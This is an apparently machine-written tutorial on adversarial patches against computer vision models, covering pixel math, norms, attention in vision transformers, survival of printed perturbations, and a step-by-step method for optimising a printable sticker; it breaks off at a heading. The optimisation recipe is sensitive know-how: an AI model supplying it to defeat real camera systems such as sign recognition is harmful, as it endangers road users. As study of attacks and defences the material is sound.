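# Adversarial patches on physical objects: how changes in space and time make image classifiers fail, and what makes a patch meaningful

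## What is an adversarial patch?

An adversarial patch is a visible change to a small part of a scene, such as a sticker on a road sign, chosen to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer. The camera records the patch with the rest of the scene, and the model mislabels the picture. The attacker does not alter the model or the image file. A person usually sees the patch too but still reads the sign correctly.

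An adversarial patch is a kind of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a trained model err. Researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters by 2004. According to the US standards institute NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025), the groups of Szegedy and Biggio independently found an efficient way to compute them in 2013, and Szegedy's group used it on image-recognition networks, with changes too faint for a person to notice. Those changes existed only in the image file. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on paper and found that classifiers still got them wrong, and Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition. In 2017, Evtimov and colleagues made stickers that caused classifiers to misread stop signs. The same year, *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the patch's name and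 presented a printable "toaster" sticker meant to work in almost any scene. The field has since spread to clothing, 3D-printed objects and projected light, and new defences against patches were still appearing in 2026.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of pixels stored as numbers. Each pixel has one number in a grey image, commonly from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and three in a colour image. A classifier takes these numbers as input and computes a score for each of its classes. The class with the highest score becomes the image's label.

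Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) shrink this to an image of four pixels and a choice of three classes: cat, dog and ship. The top row of the image is 56, 231 and the bottom row is 24, 2. For each class the classifier multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For "dog" that gives

```
1.5×56 + 1.3×231 + 2.1×24 + 0×2 + 3.2 = 437.9
```

"Cat" scores −96.8 and "ship" scores 60.75 (the slide has 61.95 because it leaves out the constant), so the label is "dog". A neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with simple non-linear steps in between, and may have millions of weights, but it still outputs scores.

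Finding good weights requires a number for how badly the classifier is doing, called the loss. Western Washington University's teaching slides define it as "a measure of how much we dislike this classifier". The usual loss for classifiers is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The probabilities are calculated by raising *e* to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

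The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training software computes the gradient for the weights, nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a large set of labelled images.

### Using the gradient against the image

An attacker can run the same procedure with the roles exchanged. In their lecture notes, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems side by side:

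```
training:   choose the weights θ to minimise   loss(θ, x, y)
attack:     choose the change δ to maximise    loss(θ, x + δ, y)
```

Here x is the image and y is its true label. The attack changes the pixels and keeps the model's weights fixed. The attacker must choose δ from a set of permitted changes. Most early work permitted a tiny change to every pixel, whereas a patch attack permits any change inside a small region. Mądry and colleagues add that the success of such attacks should not be very surprising, since ordinary training lowers the average loss on typical images and doesn't account for someone searching for images the model gets wrong.

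The four-pixel classifier is simple enough to attack by hand. Suppose the attacker wants "cat" and can only touch the bottom row. For a classifier this simple, the slope of a score with respect to a pixel is just that pixel's weight. Subtracting the dog weights from the cat weights gives −2.0 for the third pixel and +2.0 for the fourth, so the attacker should darken the third and brighten the fourth. Setting them to 0 and 255 moves "cat" up to 406.8 and "dog" down to 387.5. The label is now "cat", and the top half of the picture is exactly as it was. (Brightening the fourth pixel alone would have fallen short, with 409.2 for "cat" against 437.9 for "dog".)

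In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to take small steps. Slides from the University of Oslo (2021) describe the basic loop: compute the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the image, change the image slightly in that direction, and repeat until that class has the highest score.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

Security researchers call a statement of these things a threat model, and a success rate means little without one.

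The attack worked by hand above was targeted, meaning that its goal was one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. *PatchGuard* (2020) formulates the untargeted attack as raising the loss on the true label, and the targeted attack as lowering the loss on the label the attacker wants. In face recognition, untargeted attacks are called dodging (not being recognised as oneself) and targeted attacks are called impersonation (being recognised as a chosen other person). Targeted attacks are generally harder, so a 60% success rate for one could be more impressive than 80% for an untargeted attack on the same model.

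With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. NIST treats this mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, but can still submit many slightly different images and infer from the outputs how to adjust the attack. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build the attack on a substitute model. Such attacks often work on the real model too, because different networks trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. "Grey-box" has no settled meaning. NIST uses it for partial knowledge of the system, whereas Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, use it for attacks carried over from another model.

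A digital attack edits the image after the camera has recorded it, so the attacker needs access to the file or the data stream. A physical attack changes the scene, or the way light enters the camera, before the image is recorded. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps: compute a pattern, manufacture it, capture it with the camera, and process the resulting image with the model. Problems arise in the middle two steps because printers cannot reproduce every colour, and distance, viewing angle and lighting all alter what reaches the sensor. The survey also sorts attacks by whether the attacker intervenes at the object, at the camera, or in the space between them (with a projector's beam, for instance).

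Many patch experiments are digital, even though a patch can be used in a physical attack. Brown and colleagues measured their success rates digitally, using a computer to paste the patch into 400 test images for each patch size. They tried the printed sticker separately in a handful of real scenes.

### Classifiers and detectors

An image classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector draws a box around each object and labels it. A driver-assistance camera needs a detector because it may have to pick out a stop sign, a pedestrian and two cars in one frame.

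Brown and colleagues suggest that their sticker works because a classifier has to choose a single label even when an image contains several objects, and so learns to rely on whatever stands out most. The patch stands out more than any real object. A detector doesn't have to choose one label for the whole image, so they expected it to find a toaster where the sticker was and label everything else as before, though they did not test this. NIST also considers detectors harder to attack, because the attacker has to defeat the labelling in many overlapping boxes of different sizes.

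Success also means something different for detectors, since hiding a person so that no box appears is not the same as making a classifier output the wrong label. Papers sometimes blur this distinction. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), for example, credits Brown and colleagues with fooling object detectors, although Brown and colleagues experimented only on classifiers. Much of the evidence from streets and test tracks concerns detectors, and results for detectors can't be assumed to hold for classifiers, or vice versa.

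### The patch equation

One line of algebra describes what a patch does to an image. In the form used by Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, with the letter p for the patch's content, it is

```
x_adv = (1 − A) * x + A * p
```

Here x is the original image and x_adv the attacked one. A is the mask, a grid of the same size with a 1 wherever the patch lies and a 0 everywhere else. The asterisk means that one multiplies pixel by pixel. Take a grey image of 3 by 3 pixels and a patch that covers the four at the lower right:

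```
      x                 A                 p                x_adv

 10  20  30          0  0  0          –    –    –       10   20   30
 40  50  60          0  1  1          –  255    0       40  255    0
 70  80  90          0  1  1          –    0  255       70    0  255
```

For the pixel in the centre the equation gives (1 − 1) × 50 + 1 × 255 = 255, so the original value drops out completely. For the pixel to its left it gives (1 − 0) × 40 + 0 × p = 40, whatever p may be there, which is why the table leaves those entries of p blank. Nothing limits how far the new values may lie from the old ones. The only limit is on the number and place of the 1s in A. (The equation fits an opaque sticker best. Projected light mixes with the colour of the surface underneath, so for light p would itself depend on x.)

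The equation also gives a way to sort spatial modifications, which are changes to what is at a place in the scene or to the position, angle, shape or size of something there.

An attacker can keep A fixed and change p. The 2016 eyeglass frames work this way: the frames sit in their usual place on the face, and a computer calculates their colours. In the grid, an attacker could swap the 0s and 255s and see whether the label changes.

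An attacker can instead keep the content and change A. Some attacks on face recognition start from an ordinary cartoon sticker and search only for the position and angle at which it most disrupts recognition. In the grid, the same four values would move to the upper left and cover 10, 20, 40 and 50, while the lower right corner would return to its original values. Strictly speaking, p has to shift along with A, because moving a real sticker also moves the picture on it. For this reason, *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) and *IAP* (2025) also write the patch as a small separate image pasted at a given position.

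A patch's pattern and its position depend on each other. Working with 1,000 face images, Wei and colleagues computed patterns for patches at fixed positions on the face and found that each pattern tended to resemble the nearest facial feature, so a patch near the eye looked like a misshapen eye. When they tried those patterns elsewhere on the face, the attack mostly succeeded only close to the original position. Their method therefore searches for a pattern and a position at the same time. A later survey, *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2025), credits this joint search with cutting the number of queries from thousands to dozens.

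An attacker can also work without a patch, by turning the object or shifting it in the frame. A mask doesn't describe this well, because nothing covers the object and x itself becomes a different picture of it. Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and translations among the permitted changes one might study.

### Letting the patch change over time

A video is a series of images, so each term of the equation can have a value for each moment t:

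```
x_adv(t) = (1 − A(t)) * x(t) + A(t) * p(t)
```

In a temporal modification, the attacker's change varies while the camera records, or has its effect through the order and timing of the frames. If p varies, the pattern changes in place, as on a screen. For example, the 0s and 255s in the grid might swap between frames. If A varies, the patch moves, grows, or appears and disappears.

A modification is spatial if it stays the same on the surface of the object, even if it changes in the image. For example, when a car drives towards a stop sign, a sticker on that sign takes up more and more pixels, so A(t) changes in the recorded video. The sticker is still a spatial modification because it hasn't changed on the sign itself.

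Printed patches are poorly suited to temporal modification because they are hard to change once printed. Wei, Pu and colleagues point to light as the more adaptable medium. Their example is an attack by Pony and colleagues (2021) on action recognition, the task of naming what a person in a video is doing. The attackers used an LED lamp to shift the colour of every pixel in a frame by the same amount, and varied that amount from frame to frame. In the equation, A is 1 everywhere, so this is a temporal modification without a patch.

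## How does a patch differ from a small change to every pixel?

The patch equation limits which pixels an attacker may change but not by how much, whereas a pixel-level perturbation may change every pixel, but only slightly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) drew this contrast in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, between their own faint changes and the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues. Which limit applies affects how the attack works on the classifier and how much of it remains after printing and photographing.

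### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers compare changes by their norm, a single number for the size of a whole list of changes. Three norms are common. With δ for the list and δ₁, δ₂ and so on for its entries, they are

```
L0  =  how many entries of δ are not zero
L2  =  √(δ₁² + δ₂² + ... + δₙ²)
L∞  =  the largest entry of δ, ignoring its sign
```

L∞ stands for L-infinity. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. (L0 isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count as it was, but the name has stuck.)

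A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, each between 0 and 1. One attacker could change every value by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A second could paste in a patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each value under it by 0.5. A third could change a single pixel as much as the scale allows.

| Change | L0 (values) | Share of pixels | L2 | L∞ |
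|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint change everywhere | 150,528 | 100% | 12.2 | 0.03 |
| Patch | 7,500 | 5% | 43.3 | 0.5 |
| One pixel | 3 | 0.002% | up to 1.7 | up to 1 |

The first two L2 sizes are √150,528 × 8/255 for the faint perturbation and √7,500 × 0.5 for the patch. In L2, the patched image is 3.6 times as far from the original as the faintly altered one, although 95% of its pixels are unchanged. The sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm) is larger for the faint perturbation, at 4,722 against 3,750, so it makes little sense to call either attack "small" without naming the norm.

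*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) shows that changing a single pixel is sometimes enough to fool a classifier. The search used only the classifier's output probabilities. It started with 400 candidates, each a pixel position and a colour. For up to 100 rounds, it combined candidates into new ones and kept whichever brought the classifier closer to an error. On the 32-by-32-pixel images of the CIFAR-10 collection, changing one pixel changed the label of 22.6% to 35.2% of images, depending on the network. The paper's headline figure of 68% comes from a version of the collection that includes images with blur, rotation or stray bad pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the rate was 16% against an older network called AlexNet.

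Su and colleagues treat an image of three pixels as a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis for each pixel. A one-pixel attacker can move the point any distance, but only along one axis. A limit on L∞ lets the attacker move the point in any direction, but only within a small box. A patch attacker can move the point along more axes at once than a one-pixel attacker, but the changed pixels have to be neighbours.

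### How faint changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the power of faint changes by simple addition. Take a linear score, like that of the four-pixel classifier, and suppose that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The attacker gains most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same way. The score then rises by

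```
ε × m × n
```

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of values. For the faint perturbation in the table this comes to 8/255 × 150,528 × m, or 4,722m. If the attacker picked the signs at random, the pushes would mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size the typical shift would be about 12m, nearly 400 times smaller. This is why a classifier can cope with fairly heavy random noise and still fail on a much fainter change that someone has computed. The total also grows with n, so at the same ε an image with more pixels gives the attacker more to work with.

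Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost linearly because designers prefer nearly linear components, which are easy to train. They tested this idea with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that assumes the network is linear. It computes the gradient of the loss once, then shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, it made one neural network mislabel 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For a simple linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A shift of 0.25 is noticeable, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

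Later measurements count against the strict version of the argument, in which scores are exactly linear. If they were, a shift 16 times as large would have 16 times the effect. Yet the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for every ε from 2/255 to 32/255. Kurakin and colleagues found that attacks which recompute the gradient after each small step are generally more effective than one big step, which suggests that the best direction changes between steps. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the output bends more often along the line from an image to its attacked version than along random lines, and concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. These results rule out exact linearity, but an output with many slight bends can still rise steadily,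 so the weaker claim that the effects of many small pixel changes mostly add up could still be true.

### Strong evidence from one place

If all the weights had the same size, the patch in the table would shift a linear score by at most 3,750m, which is less than the nearly invisible perturbation would. Adding up pixel changes therefore doesn't explain the patch's advantage, which comes from the way a network combines information from different parts of the image.

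A convolutional network, the standard kind of image classifier before transformers, computes features at a grid of places and averages them before it assigns class scores. As *PatchGuard* points out, one can just as well score each cell of the grid separately and then average the scores, with the same result. ResNet-50, a widely used network of this kind, ends in a grid of 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose a patch affects 4 of these 49 cells. In each of the other 45, the true class leads the attacker's class by 2 points. Together they give the true class a lead of 90 points, so the label flips if each patch cell favours the wrong class by more than 90 / 4 = 22.5 points. With 23 points each, the sum is

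```
45 cells × (+2)    =  +90
 4 cells × (−23)   =  −92
                      ----
total                  −2      average over 49 cells: −0.04
```

The image gets the wrong label even though the true class leads in 45 of the 49 cells and would win a simple vote among them. Averaging does not limit how much one cell can contribute, and several defences against patches work by adding such a limit.

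Measurements in *PatchGuard* partly support the example. Patches covering 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50 mislabel 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and the attacked images contained cells with extremely high scores for the wrong class. However, the patches also affected far more cells than they covered. The share of cells that would give a wrong label on their own rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, an increase of about 12 of the 49 cells.

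A patch can influence distant cells because each cell's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it, is so large. In ResNet-50 it measures 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the whole image. The patch's influence on a cell drops steeply with distance from the centre of that cell's receptive field. A real patch therefore seems to combine a few enormous scores with a weaker effect on many other cells, so the example with four cells is too simple.

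Almost 60% of the cells would mislabel a clean photograph on their own, yet the network as a whole is usually right. Presumably the cells on the object give the correct class high scores, while the others spread weaker scores over many different classes. If so, the strength of the evidence matters more than the number of cells, even without an attack.

Even smaller patches can work away from the object. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) computed patches for 14 target classes, each covering 2% of the image, and pasted them into the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. The classifier ranked the target class first in 74.1% of cases. Many of the patches looked like miniatures of their target, with fur, eyes or beaks. The results varied widely between targets. With a baseball patch, the average probability of "baseball" was above 0.9 for most kinds of photograph, while with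 a volcano patch, the average probability of "volcano" was usually below 0.2. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a baseball has a distinctive local structure, whereas a volcano is recognized by its overall shape. We would expect this difference if patches work by supplying local evidence.

### Does the patch work because it stands out?

Brown and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that their sticker is more salient than any real object. Their control experiment fits this, because a pasted-in picture of a real toaster fooled the classifiers much less often than the computed patch did.

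Karmon and colleagues tried to test directly the claim that the patch is the most salient thing in the image. They adjusted all the pixels of patched images by gradient steps until the original label came back, and tracked where the corrections fell. If the claim were true, the corrections should concentrate on the patch. In each of 1,400 combinations of patch and photograph, they looked for the patch-sized window with the largest total correction. This window overlapped the patch in only 5.4% of cases, and in 0.6% when they chose it by its single largest correction. A window placed at random would overlap a corner patch about 2.7% of the time. They concluded that the network often barely attributes its error to the patch.

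This test is weaker than it looks because a gradient measures how much a small change would affect the output, which can be very different from how much a region has contributed to it. In the example with 49 cells, the four patch cells cause the whole error, but raising any cell's score by one point moves the average by 1/49, whether or not the cell lies under the patch. A gradient test at the level of the cells would therefore not distinguish the patch cells from the others. The result counts against the idea that the output is most sensitive to changes at the patch, but not against the local-evidence explanation.

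### Attention in vision transformers

Salience is easier to examine in vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, because they explicitly compute how much weight each part of the image gets. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token. From each token it computes three more lists, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a similarity. It then converts these similarities into weights that add up to 1, using the same formula that turns class scores into probabilities, and updates each token with the weighted average of all the values. As *PatchCURE* (2023) notes, this lets every layer use the entire image.

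An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 such tiles. If all similarities are 0, each tile has a weight of 1/196, or about 0.5%. If an attacker raises one tile's similarity to 10, its weight becomes

```
e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 195)  =  0.991
```

and the other 195 tiles share what is left. In the averaged grid, each patch cell kept a fixed share of 1/49 however extreme its score was. In a transformer, a patch can increase its own share.

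Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) built an attack on this weakness in *Give Me Your Attention*. They observed that in trained transformers the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another, so a single key that moves towards the query cluster can become the best match for most queries at once. Their attack computes a patch that moves its own key in this way. They placed a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top left corner, where it covered exactly one tile and 0.5% of the image. With white-box access, it reduced the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B on 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 85.0% to 0.1%. An ordinary attack with a patch of the same size reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 49.0%.

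The comparison somewhat favors ResNet-50, since a patch in the middle of the image might hurt a convolutional network more, as Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't prove that attention was the cause. An ordinary attack that only raised the loss reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1%, while DeiT-B, which has the same design but a different training recipe, still got 13.1% right under the attention attack.

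Their experiments on DETR, a detector that contains a transformer, isolate the cause better. One version of the attack did not use the detector's output and only redirected attention in the first transformer layer. With a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image, this lowered one DETR model's mean average precision (a standard score for detectors, with a maximum of 100) from 54 to 2, while the ordinary attack only lowered it to 32. On another DETR model, the attention-only attack left a score of 30, so the effect varies a lot.

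The patch sat in a corner, and the evaluation excluded boxes that mostly overlapped it, so the missing detections were elsewhere in the picture. A patch can therefore change DETR's output for other objects, at least when the attacker designs it to suppress detections. Brown and colleagues had expected a detector's other labels to stay the same.

Recent work still relies on this explanation. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes patches on vision transformers as an "attention hijack" that inflates the weight of the patch's own token. *PatchGuard* (2025), an anomaly detection paper unrelated to the 2020 defence of the same name, sorts medical images into five groups by how widely the network spreads its attention. It finds that attacks do less damage where attention is more spread out. Because it deals with perturbations in general, it supports the link between concentrated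 attention and vulnerability more than any particular claim about patches.

### Printing and photographing a faint change

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether faint perturbations would survive printing. They printed clean and altered photographs on office paper and took pictures of the sheets with a phone, pointed roughly straight at the page in normal indoor lighting. Software used QR codes in the corners to straighten and crop each image before passing it to a classifier, Inception v3. Each experiment used 102 images.

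They compared three attacks. One was the fast gradient sign method. Another took many small steps and recomputed the gradient each time. The last also took small steps but aimed for the class that the network considered least likely. With changes of up to 16/255, the results were:

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of clean prints | Attacks undone by printing and photographing |
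|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Many steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Many steps, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that almost always worked on digital files worked least often when the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues think that attacks with many steps rely on subtle combinations of pixel values, which the printer and camera destroy. In separate digital tests, changing brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the first two attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the attacks that used many steps.

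Blur greatly weakens a small change to every pixel because neighbouring changes can cancel out. For example, if four neighbouring values change by +8, −8, −8 and +8, and one camera pixel covers all four, the changes average to 0 and the perturbation disappears. Blur weakens a patch with broad areas of strong colour much less.

Faint perturbations can sometimes work after printing, though. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and found that ordinary faint perturbations no longer worked once printed. The fast method had done better in Kurakin's experiment, perhaps because the equipment or images differed. When the attack instead computed its loss from the classifier's predictions on the printed and photographed images, accuracy dropped to zero in many cases. These perturbations did poorly as plain image files, so they seem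 to have been fitted to the printer and camera as well as to the classifier.

Both experiments used printed photographs, so the attacker controlled the background as well as the object. With a real washing machine, an attacker who wanted to alter every pixel would also have to alter the room around it, while an attacker using a patch only has to control the patch's surface.

### The objection from distance and angle

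Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that a moving camera records an object from many distances and angles. They computed perturbations for photographs of stop signs, allowing much larger changes than Kurakin's team had, and printed the results on A4 paper. From half a metre away, the YOLO detector found 65% of the clean signs but 29% of those altered by an attack that changed the image in many small steps. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect at that distance.

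Lu and colleagues then fixed larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one drive, it classified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could use the majority classification from recent frames, and that physical adversarial examples might be a curiosity.

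One set of their perturbed signs, however, became more effective with distance. At half a metre, the YOLO detector found 47% of them and 67% of the clean signs; at 1.5 metres, it found 7% and 30%. They had computed these perturbations with the fast method on a traffic-sign classifier, which produced coarser patterns that remained more visible from further away. This suggests that the scale of the pattern matters more than distance itself. The experiment is also weak evidence about classifiers, because they tested all the signs on YOLO, even those designed to fool the classifier. And at 1.5 metres YOLO missed at least 70% of the clean signs, so there were few detections for the attacks to disrupt.

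More importantly, none of the attacks accounted for distance or angle when computing the pattern. Lu and colleagues recognized this and asked whether anyone could make an example that works under most viewing conditions. Athalye's group soon 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from many angles, and Evtimov's group made its stickers for stop signs. In December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, by three of the four original objectors (Lu, Sibai and Fabry), reported physical objects that fooled both YOLO and another standard detector, Faster R-CNN, though the method needed large perturbations. The original objection holds for patterns computed for a single view, but not for physical attacks in general.

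### Access, reuse and visibility

Both faint perturbations and patches can be designed for a single image or to work across many. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single faint pattern that works on most photographs. Their method goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the method adds the smallest extra change that does, then trims the pattern to stay within the limit, here 10/255. Depending on the network, the pattern changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs. The pattern computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of five other networks. These attacks were untargeted, and most images ended up with one of a few labels.

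A patch may work only on the image and at the position it was computed for. When Karmon and colleagues computed patches for one image and one position, moving a patch by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence. The patch's pixel values could exceed the normal range in that experiment, so the attack was purely digital. To make reusable patches, they used a different procedure that picked a new image and position at random for every step. Reuse depends on the range of images and positions the attacker prepares for, whether the change is a patch or a small change to every pixel.

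White-box access helps with both attacks, and both can work on other models, so knowledge of the model doesn't separate them either. Kurakin's team showed its prints to a phone app that used a different model, and the app's labels changed. Brown's team had some success with its sticker on another company's app, but only when the sticker filled a large part of the image.

The clearest difference is that a patch may work on any visible surface in the scene. Even a universal perturbation has to change every pixel, so the attacker needs the image file, a printout that fills the view, or something over the lens. But people can see a patch. Kurakin and colleagues kept their changes to 16/255 because people perceive changes that small as slight noise, if at all. Brown and colleagues argue that many systems run without anyone checking the inputs, and that a person who does notice a sticker may take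 it for art.

### Why training against faint changes may not stop a patch

A common defence against faint perturbations is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But this training only covers small changes to each pixel. A patch that changes pixel values by 0.5 exceeds a limit of 8/255 by a factor of about 16, and the training images contain nothing like it.

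For a linear classifier one can work out how far the protection extends. Let W be the sum of the sizes of all the weights. As Goodfellow and colleagues show, the worst faint perturbation reduces the true class's lead by ε × W. Suppose training has produced a lead just above 8/255 × W, so that no faint change within the limit can flip the label. A patch that changes values by 0.5 can reduce the lead by 0.5 times the weights underneath it. It therefore succeeds if those weights make up more than

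```
(8/255) / 0.5  =  6.3%  of W
```

The 50 by 50 patch covers 5% of the image, so it can fool the classifier from any spot that holds slightly more than 5% of the weight. If the patch can change pixel values by a full 1, the threshold drops to 3.1%, and a spot with average weight is enough. A larger lead would raise the threshold, and deep networks are not linear, but this simple case shows that a classifier can be completely safe from faint changes to every pixel and still be easy to fool with a patch.

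Experiments support this, though the older ones are indirect. Brown and colleagues stated that defending against small perturbations is not enough, but they did not test this with their own patch. They relied on earlier studies in which adversarially trained digit classifiers failed against larger changes, including changes to the background. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network vulnerable to ordinary attacks may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. Protection can be limited even against the kind of change used in training. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on their universal perturbations, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%.

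Training transformers against faint changes could still give them some protection against patches, if concentrated attention is what makes transformers vulnerable to them. In the 2025 *PatchGuard* experiments, the network with adversarial training spread its attention more widely than the ordinary one. Only tests with patches would show how much protection this gives, since accuracy under faint changes doesn't measure it.

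## How is a printed patch computed so that it survives the camera?

A patch computed for one image and one position can stop working if it shifts by a single pixel, and in a photograph its position, size, angle, lighting and sharpness all change at once. Because the attacker cannot know which photograph the classifier will receive, the standard remedy is to optimise the pattern's average effect over many simulated photographs, a method called expectation over transformation. Some methods also penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce and detail that a camera cannot resolve, and some force the pattern to look like an ordinary picture.

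### Averaging over views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method and used it on whole objects. An ordinary targeted attack raises the log-probability of the target class for one image. Athalye's group averaged over many altered copies of the image instead:

```
choose x' to maximise the average over t of
     log P(target | t(x'))  −  λ × distance( t(x'), t(x) )
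```

Here x is the original, x' is the attacker's version, and t is a randomly drawn transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness. The second term keeps the object recognisable, and λ sets that term's weight. The distance compares the two versions after the transformation because the classifier receives them in that form.

For a solid object, x is the colouring of its surface and t is a computer rendering of the object at some angle, distance and brightness. In any one pose, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the computer can trace the gradient back from the pixels to the surface colours. It samples new poses at every step and averages their gradients. Suppose brightening one spot would raise the log-probability at a rate of 0.8 in one pose and 0.4 in another, but lower it at 0.3 in a third. The average is +0.3, so the computer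 brightens the spot, even though this hurts the attack in the third pose.

Athalye and colleagues first tested 200 surface patterns in simulation, using 20 random target labels for each of ten objects. The classifier, Inception v3, gave the target label in 83.4% of views on average, but the rate varied widely between patterns. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from many sides.

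| Object (target) | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle ("rifle") | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball ("espresso") | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target label, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle.

A hundred photographs of one turtle provide good evidence about viewing angles, but only two objects were tested, so there is little evidence of how often such an object would work. The method also gives no guarantee for conditions outside the simulated range. Widening that range to include shifting and resizing as well as rotation usually requires a pattern that differs more from the original.

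### The toaster sticker, step by step

The turtle isn't a patch, since the attackers recoloured its whole surface. Brown and colleagues used a variant of the method for a separate sticker, and averaged over the scene and the sticker's position as well as over its size and angle. They define a patch application operator, paste(p, x, l, t), which transforms the patch p by t (turning and resizing it) and then pastes it into the image x at location l. The objective is

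```
choose p to maximise the average over x, l and t of
     log P(target | paste(p, x, l, t))
```

Nobody can compute this average over every possible scene, so the computer estimates it from samples:

1. Draw some training images, and for each one a random position, size and angle.
2. Transform the patch accordingly and paste it in.
3. Run the classifier and compute the log-probability of "toaster".
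4. Compute the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels, and move them a small step in the direction that raises the average.

The loop then repeats with new images. This procedure is called gradient ascent. Because the backgrounds vary, a change to the patch lasts only if it helps in most scenes.

The logarithm affects which patch wins. Compare two patches, each seen in three views:

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Mean probability | Mean log-probability |
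|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patch | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.65 | −1.56 |
| Second patch | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 |

The first patch has the higher mean probability but fails in one view out of three. The second always gets the target label, since no other class can have more than 0.40. The logarithm ranks the second patch higher because log 0.01 is −4.61, which outweighs the near-perfect results in the other two views.

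Using the logarithm of the target's probability also gives more weight to views where the patch fails. If P is the target's probability, a small rise in the target's score increases P at a rate of P × (1 − P), but increases log P at a rate of 1 − P. With plain probabilities, a view at 0.01 and a view at 0.99 both have a rate of 0.0099, so they count equally. With logarithms, the rates are 0.99 and 0.01, so the failed view counts 99 times as much as the successful one.

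Still, a better score does not always mean more successes. A patch with a probability of 0.2 in every view scores −1.61 and may never get the target label. A patch with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.001 in three views scores −2.31, which is worse, but gets the target label in two of them. An attack's success rate therefore has to be measured separately.

### What the sticker achieved

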